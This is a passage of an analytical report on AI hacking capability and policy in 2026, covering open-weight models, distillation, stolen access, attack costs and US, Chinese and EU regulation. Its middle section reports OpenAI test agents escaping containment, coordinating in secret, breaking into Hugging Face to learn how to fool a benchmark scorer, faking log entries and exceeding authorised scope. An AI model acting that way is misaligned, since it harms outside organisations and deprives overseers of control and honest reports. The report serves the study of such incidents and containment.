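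Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release, the best closed models were those of January or February, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview until April. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3.

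The two accounts may differ because they measure different things. A model can write some complete exploits, as Mythos Preview did, but do so less often than Mythos Preview or against easier software. Anthropic also had an interest in its conclusion, which made its forecast look right and a competitor look careless.

Anthropic correctly predicted that a developer would publish a strong hacking model with weak safeguards, but it happened sooner than Anthropic expected. It is too early to say whether "many" companies will have one. OpenAI already had GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made the forecast, so GLM-5.3 is the only new case, and it is disputed.

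### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also learn from public models related to the withheld one through distillation. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors distill their models without permission.

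In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting American AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies called this extraction the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

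In the best-known accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot had not responded when Business Standard published *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Some AI experts doubt the claim, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*. thezvi thinks distillation helped but was "nothing close to the whole story", because Kimi K3 is also the largest open model so far and its size explains much of the improvement.

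Even if Moonshot did copy Claude, it may have gained little hacking skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would contain few good exploits for another model to learn from. This could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but badly at writing exploits. If so, safeguards on public models not only block criminals' requests but also keep some hacking skill out of models trained on their answers.

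The explanation is plausible but unproven. thezvi also thinks Kimi K3's benchmark scores overstate how well it works in practice, so it may be weaker than its scores suggest at everything, not just hacking. Researchers could test this by comparing how far Kimi K3 trails Claude on subjects Anthropic blocks with how far it trails on similarly difficult subjects Anthropic allows. Models can also learn to hack without copying. Z.ai faces the same accusation of copying, yet its GLM-5.3 impressed Anthropic and Irregular.

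### Stolen access

In November, John Hultquist highlighted the theft of access to AI models. Such theft lets attackers use a restricted model without waiting, if the stolen account includes it. An attacker might take a customer's password or the key that the customer's software uses to connect to the model, then use the model or sell the access.

The risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each of 200 organisations has a 1% chance of losing an account to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

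1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

With ten organisations it would be about 10%. The lab can still watch and close a stolen account, but if the weights were stolen, everyone the thief shared them with would no longer have to wait for the model. A company that wanted to copy the model could also use a stolen account with few blocks to get exploits that the public version refuses to write.

### Which models attackers choose

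The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of the ARTEX framework and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the notice that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, attackers liked the models' balance of ability and low cost, and their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

DeepSeek's price and ability support the view that these attackers don't need a better model, but its lack of guardrails is evidence against it. Some attackers may want a stronger model and settle for DeepSeek because the stronger one refuses their requests. In that case the safeguards are working, and those attackers would switch if a lab removed the safeguards. The attackers in CrowdStrike's four Claude Code campaigns used a better model despite its refusals, although cheaper models with fewer safeguards were available.

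The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks, one through a public website and the other through another company's network. DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks on average, and the best model OpenAI offers to trusted partners completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. At $3 per attempt, the gang in the pump company example would cover its computing costs if about one attempt in 17,000 succeeded.

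The Israeli company A Security got an even more favourable result for the Chinese models. It built new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have seen them in training, and gave every model the same 100 leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 each. GPT-5.6 Sol found fewer, at $31.85 each. These prices don't include the cost of finding the leads, and the test included none of Anthropic's models.

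These results are consistent with the large gap on ExploitBench. Cheap models do nearly as well as expensive ones on ordinary web applications and simulated company networks, which resemble most of what attackers have targeted so far. They do much worse than expensive ones at taking over a modern browser. A spy who needs a browser exploit would still gain a lot from access to a restricted model.

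The mass attack on PaperCut's customers ran on a DeepSeek model. That is hard to reconcile with Semafor's argument, made a week after Kimi K3's release, that open Chinese models did not yet seem able to do much damage. The attack used flaws that PaperCut had already announced, so withholding a model that is better at discovering flaws would not have stopped it.

### Finding a flaw and recognising one

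Some sceptics argued in April 2026 that nobody needed Mythos Preview even to find flaws, claiming that small open models could reproduce the findings Anthropic had used to demonstrate it. Others replied that recognising a flaw in code someone has already selected is easier than finding it in a whole program.

Suppose, for example, that a program has 10,000 functions (small sections of code) and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A small model flags 90% of flawed functions but also wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If testers show it only the ten flawed functions, it flags nine and looks excellent. If it has to read the whole program, it flags the same nine along with about 500 sound ones, and someone has to work out which of the flagged functions are actually flawed.

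A weak model's false alarms used to make it nearly useless for finding flaws, but an agent can now check each report by trying to exploit the suspected flaw. Checking all 509 suspected flaws at $3 each would cost about $1,500, or $170 for each real flaw, provided the agent could tell a working exploit from a failed one. A good scaffold can therefore make up for part of a model's weakness. The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its system of agents already outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), though Aisle was describing its own product.

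Memory can also make a model look better at finding flaws than it is. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it notice what had changed. Remembering the original code would not help an attacker find a flaw that was already in it. Irregular had also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory.

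### What defenders can do in six months

A lead is useful only if defenders can find, fix and install within it. Counting from the day defenders get the model, a flaw is closed in time if

day found + days to fix + days to install ≤ days of lead.

Suppose attackers take 180 days to catch up with a withheld model. In that time, the model finds 1,000 flaws every 30 days, software makers take 90 days to fix each one, and customers take another 30 days to install the fix. Only the flaws found in the first 60 days, 2,000 of the 6,000 total, are patched before attackers catch up.

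If software makers cut the time they take to fix flaws from 90 days to 60, they would close another 1,000 flaws, as many as withholding the model for an extra 30 days would. A rival can't cancel the gain from faster repair by publishing a model. Faster repair also helps with flaws that attackers already know about and with exploits that they build from fixes.

Anthropic's partners may have had a head start of less than six months. Mythos Preview was announced in early April, about 145 days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview and repairs took as long as in the example, only flaws found in the first 25 days were fixed by then. If GLM-5.3 was less capable, the partners still had access to a stronger model than the one being released.

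Researchers could best judge how well defenders used the lead by testing the defenders' software with the first open-weight model that matches the withheld one. They would have it attack the April versions of programs that Glasswing's partners maintain, then the versions available on the day its weights came out. They would repeat the test on similar programs outside Glasswing to account for the flaws that ordinary maintenance removes.

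Suppose the model can exploit 200 flaws in the partners' April versions and 40 in the later ones, while the number in the other programs falls from 200 to 160. Ordinary maintenance would probably have removed about 40 of the partners' flaws, and early access roughly 120 more. Researchers would also need to know how many customers had installed the later versions, because a customer still running the April version would have all 200 flaws, and attackers would now have a model that could exploit them.

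## Attacks by the labs' own test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. No customer had asked them to do it, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that carried out most of the attack. Identity checks, limits on customers' requests and staged releases could not have prevented the attack, because they only apply once people outside the lab can use a model.

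The earlier formula for choosing between a wide and a restricted release leaves out any damage from testing, because a lab has to train and test a model before choosing, and the damage is the same either way. To reduce it, the lab has to leave hacking skills out of the model, slow down, or test more safely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, one of the exploit-writing benchmarks described earlier. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use one particular flaw to capture a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without its usual classifiers to measure their full ability, according to its technical report on the incident.

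Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw did not allow the attack that the task required. OpenAI's tests included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up in their discussions.

The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research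 model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided up the work. One gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others, to get results that would help the group, ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their task.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had gone from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the components that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

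The agents also used a server that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. If the pump company left a test server open, an escaped agent could use it in the same way to attack someone else.

Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, Hugging Face had staff who could respond, and they shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. But a large share of the agents, including the main organisers, had stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. It is therefore unclear how far the agents would have got if they had kept running, or how much Hugging Face's response limited the damage.

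### Why the agents attacked

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that most of the agents had a different goal.

Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not used such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

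The two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because the researchers used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the very long transcripts and had little time to check the results. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

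There is better evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Recognising this rarely stopped them, although at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent made one command look like another. The faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, aimed at the scorer rather than at people.

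OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. When a tool was missing or broken, some agents got around the limits of their environment, finished the task and earned a reward, which made the model more likely to do the same again. One agent had to set the time on a post on a practice social media site that had no option for doing so. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

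The outside investigation did not cover training. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine which training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

### Who knew, and when

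| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent with a spreadsheet task tries to break out to fetch a file it cannot reach |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices disallowed access and the use of a message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the software service |
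| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after repairs |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
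| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week after it ended. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight, because the staff who investigated that alert already knew that agents were leaving each other messages and using the software service to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the messages were, and admits that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

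The company also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but a new kind of misbehaviour is harder to detect than an incident the company has already studied.

### Misconfigured tests and known limits

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. Irregular's tests of models from Meta and Google also led to incidents.

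In a misconfigured test, a model told to attack a network can mistake a real system it can reach for part of the exercise, and attack it. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents had recognised that the target was out of bounds. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Teaching a model to respect limits does little good if the testers have set the limits in the wrong place. Cutting off the test environment from the internet helps in both cases.

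California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the allegation is true, OpenAI's agents had entered a government's systems weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

### Measuring unrequested attacks

AISI has published two sets of figures on how often agents exceed their instructions. In August it reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 14%. Agents in these cyber tests already had hacking tools and orders to attack something, so the figure is a poor guide to how often they would exceed their instructions during ordinary office work.

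In September AISI reported that in 29.2% of runs GPT-6 Astra had completed a supply-chain attack that nobody requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. All the runs took place in a simulation. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, which customers would not have had access to.

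The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra respected security limits more often than its predecessor. This may be because AISI counted completed attacks, and a more skilled model completes more of the attacks it starts. If, hypothetically, both models started such an attack in 40% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, they would complete attacks in 6.3% and 29.2% of runs despite being equally willing to attack. The number of attempts would show whether Astra was more willing to attack or only better at it, though the number of completed attacks matters more to a possible victim.

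### Pauses and new containment

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. In August it announced the two-week pause in training described earlier, and it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Anthropic also halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

In its August report, OpenAI promised stricter limits on internet access, stronger isolation for risky code, and monitoring of the models' reasoning during training and tests. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, so these changes were either not enough or not yet complete. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier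 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the new defences. The agents found flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and the research model's behaviour had shown that an agent may make a great deal of effort.

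METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found more weaknesses during an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded assessors in November, so METR may now be better able to check.

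OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. According to press reports in late September, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a lab holding back a model because of the model's own behaviour rather than how customers might use it. The delay to OpenAI's wider programme was short. The two announced pauses totalled 25 days, and by the end of November the company was offering the public a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with cyber blocks.

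### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He argued that the break-in "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other people's systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

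Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI had told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has separately informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

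The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court might count many more. Even then, the state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct could matter more.

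OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The incidents at other labs support his first point, but they don't rebut the charge that this break-in was foreseeable. OpenAI's own timeline contains plenty of evidence for that charge.

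Much of what the state knows comes from OpenAI's disclosures, so a heavy penalty might lead other labs to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry, and admit that it influenced some of their decisions about how to write and edit their report. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce the problem, because a lab could no longer avoid trouble by keeping quiet. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

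### Whether the tests are worth their risk

OpenAI says it needs these tests to know what its models can do and to design safeguards for them. This is a good argument, since Astra's danger rating and AISI's results on Zero Energy both came from tests with safeguards switched off. If labs stopped testing, their models would still be able to hack, and criminals might be the first to find out. Such work can also help defenders directly. While testing its new containment, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses, and its maintainers released corrected versions.

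The case against testing is that some of the harm falls on people outside the lab. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials afterwards. But most of that harm came from how OpenAI ran the test. It ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days, on tasks that included many impossible ones. A shared service connected the agents to each other and, indirectly, to the internet.

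Numbers on that scale make rare failures likely. Suppose a lab runs 20,000 agents and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. The chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If the lab made each escape a hundred times less likely, the chance would fall to about 2%. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI made its models about a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the test by giving them the instructions and software setup that its customers' models have. Telling a model to stay inside the test should not much affect how well it attacks the program it was given, so this precaution seems to have little downside. It can't be the only precaution, because the July agents were also instructed to use only the intended flaw, and they went to great lengths to get around those instructions.

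Isolation is more dependable because it does not rely on the model behaving well. It makes some tests less realistic, since real hackers can look things up online and download tools, but a lab can copy much of that material into the closed environment. Removing the impossible tasks would also help, though a lab still needs to learn what its agents do when stuck, because customers will give them impossible tasks too.

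Labs may also find the next incident harder to investigate. The July agents plainly wrote out their plans, including how they would deceive the scorer, but Astra's written reasoning is less revealing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

The agent that tried to break out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and nobody had asked it to attack anything, so banning hacking tests would not have removed the danger. Labs need the same containment for ordinary training as for hacking tests, and they are much less likely to give up ordinary training.

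## What governments require of the labs

Governments can claim to act for Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and for the pump company, which has no say in which hacking models the labs release. On 2 June 2026 the US government asked labs for an early look at their best hacking models. Ten days later it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models, and Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off worldwide.

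### Who should decide

The main argument for leaving release decisions to companies is that a lab knows its own model best and can change a safeguard in hours. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the process, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that if a government can demand guardrails against cyberweapons today, it might later demand that a model agree with federal policy.

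One argument for government involvement is that a lab profits from a release while other people suffer most of the damage. Intelligence agencies may also know things about attackers that they cannot tell a company. Some labs want governments to have more power. Amodei, who favours mandatory safety tests, wrote two days before the order against his company that a "qualified third party" should run them, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests showed it was unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

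The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes dividing the job between two agencies. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, which already tests models by agreement with the labs, would judge how dangerous a model is. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only if CAISI had made a written finding against it. Emergency orders would go to Congress within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, with companies having a significant say in it.

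An advantage of the Atlantic Council's version is that the people measuring the danger would neither sell the model nor have the power to punish its maker. But CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director, and labs may tell it less if their disclosures can lead to a ban.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

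The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a review that takes all 30 could shorten the defenders' head start. In the earlier example, only flaws found in the first 60 days were fixed before attackers caught up. If the partners started 30 days late, they would fix 1,000 flaws in time instead of 2,000. The loss would be smaller if the lab needed that month for its own tests anyway. R&D World (2026) reports that the window had been 90 days, which in this example would have left the partners no time.

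The order also tells agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. If funded, the clearinghouse could ease the bottleneck that overwhelmed open-source maintainers. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget. The report also warns that the voluntary review will miss models if major developers decline to take part, and that a government store of model details and threat data would attract attackers.

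### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

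The usual explanation is that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

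There are other explanations. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions reports that unauthorised people had got into restricted models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the demonstration. Anthropic's description is not entirely reassuring, because an attacker could exploit the same flaws that a model finds in order to fix them. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same, as Anthropic says, shutting down Fable 5 took little away from attackers. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

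Some people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. However, two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, so Anthropic was not the only company it slowed down.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used its power to impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter. Export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That rule fits a model's weights fairly well, but someone who uses a model online never receives the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many members thought existing law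 did not cover it. An essay from the Harvard Law Review considers the theory that a model's dangerous answers are the exports, but objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

### What the shutdown cost defenders

The White House had shared Anthropic's aim of giving defenders a head start, but critics said the directive worked against that aim. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that the directive was meant to stop attackers but ended up hurting defenders.

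An 18-day shutdown would leave 600 flaws undiscovered at the rate in the earlier example, 1,000 every 30 days. The real loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other models kept running and Glasswing's partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all, but no one outside can know that. If Sacks was right about the method, the pause gave Anthropic time to deal with it.

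Commerce first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted them on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) lists the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those commitments or circumstances change. The two sides negotiated in private, so other labs still cannot tell what would lead to the same order.

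### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or the start date. More than two months later, the framework was still unpublished, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen a preview, but most open-source developers had not.

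In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but the June directive showed every lab what might happen if it displeased the government. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he objects to doing it in secret, because a president could then hold back one company's model and approve its rival's.

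A licensing system needs a duty to ask permission and a penalty for going ahead without it. The June order rejects the duty, but the directive showed that the government could impose something like the penalty. Altman publicly called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news", which suggests that OpenAI complied reluctantly. This is decent evidence of government pressure, but it comes from one order and one request. It would be a better test if a lab refused a request and released its model anyway.

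On 4 August, officials told the leading American labs that the framework would not cover open-weight models, The Straits Times reported. The exemption leaves out the models that most known ARTEX users have chosen. One practical argument for it is that Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand their models to the NSA, and CAISI can download and test published weights, as it did with Kimi K3. But a test after publication comes too late to stop the release. The exemption could also create a bad incentive, if an American lab could avoid review by publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise qualify.

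### China's draft export ban

The ban that China's commerce ministry proposed in October would cover AI tools that can threaten military targets or attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that language models officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on overseas deployment. The proposal was still a draft in November, when China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

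An export ban controls which countries a tool reaches, so it does little to stop criminals at home. The suspect in the South Korean bank thefts was probably in China and could have used a Chinese model even under a ban. The ban might do more to stop gangs elsewhere, because many attackers depend on free Chinese models, and fewer would be available if "world-leading" models stayed in China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks of such models only if governments apply them at the right points. A Chinese ban could stop a model from being published, but it could not recall the DeepSeek models that attackers already have.

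### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has had binding rules for the largest models since August 2025. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by simulating attacks on its safeguards. It must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyber offence as one of four risks they should always examine.

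The developer does not need approval before releasing a model. Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission gained powers in August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An open-weight model that poses a systemic risk is not exempt from these duties.

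The EU AI Act fills the gap the US government left, at least for large models offered in Europe. Its weakness is that it first measures danger by the computing power used to train a model. A smaller model trained on a stronger one's answers may hack well and still fall below the threshold, although the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk.

### Allied governments' access

Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the June directive made no public exception for allied officials. A disagreement between Washington and one company could therefore interrupt an ally's access too. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, warned that unpredictable pauses could push foreign governments and companies towards Chinese models.

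When Commerce lifted the controls, it still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council. In October it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework stopped labs from sharing covered models with foreign governments. Britain kept some access, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and later tested GPT-6.2 Astra. This is weak evidence that other allies have access, because few have a testing institute with such close ties to the labs. If Britain lost its access, the United States would also suffer, because its public debate about Astra now relies partly on a British test.

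### How the measures compare

| Measure | Models covered | Who judges them | Binding? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | Closed models above a classified level of hacking skill | NSA, with other agencies | No | No |
| US directive, 12 to 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, without a published test | Yes | Neither model had them |
| Chinese draft | Tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets; perhaps "world-leading" models | Commerce ministry | If adopted | Probably, because publishing weights lets foreigners download them |
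| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, with checks by the Commission | Yes | Yes |

Of these measures, only the American framework sets its threshold by testing hacking skill directly, but labs can decline to take part. The EU can compel a lab to act, though its threshold is a poor guide to hacking skill. A government could combine direct testing with legal compulsion by requiring a hacking test for every large model, open or closed, before release. Amodei proposed roughly this.

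### Changes by December

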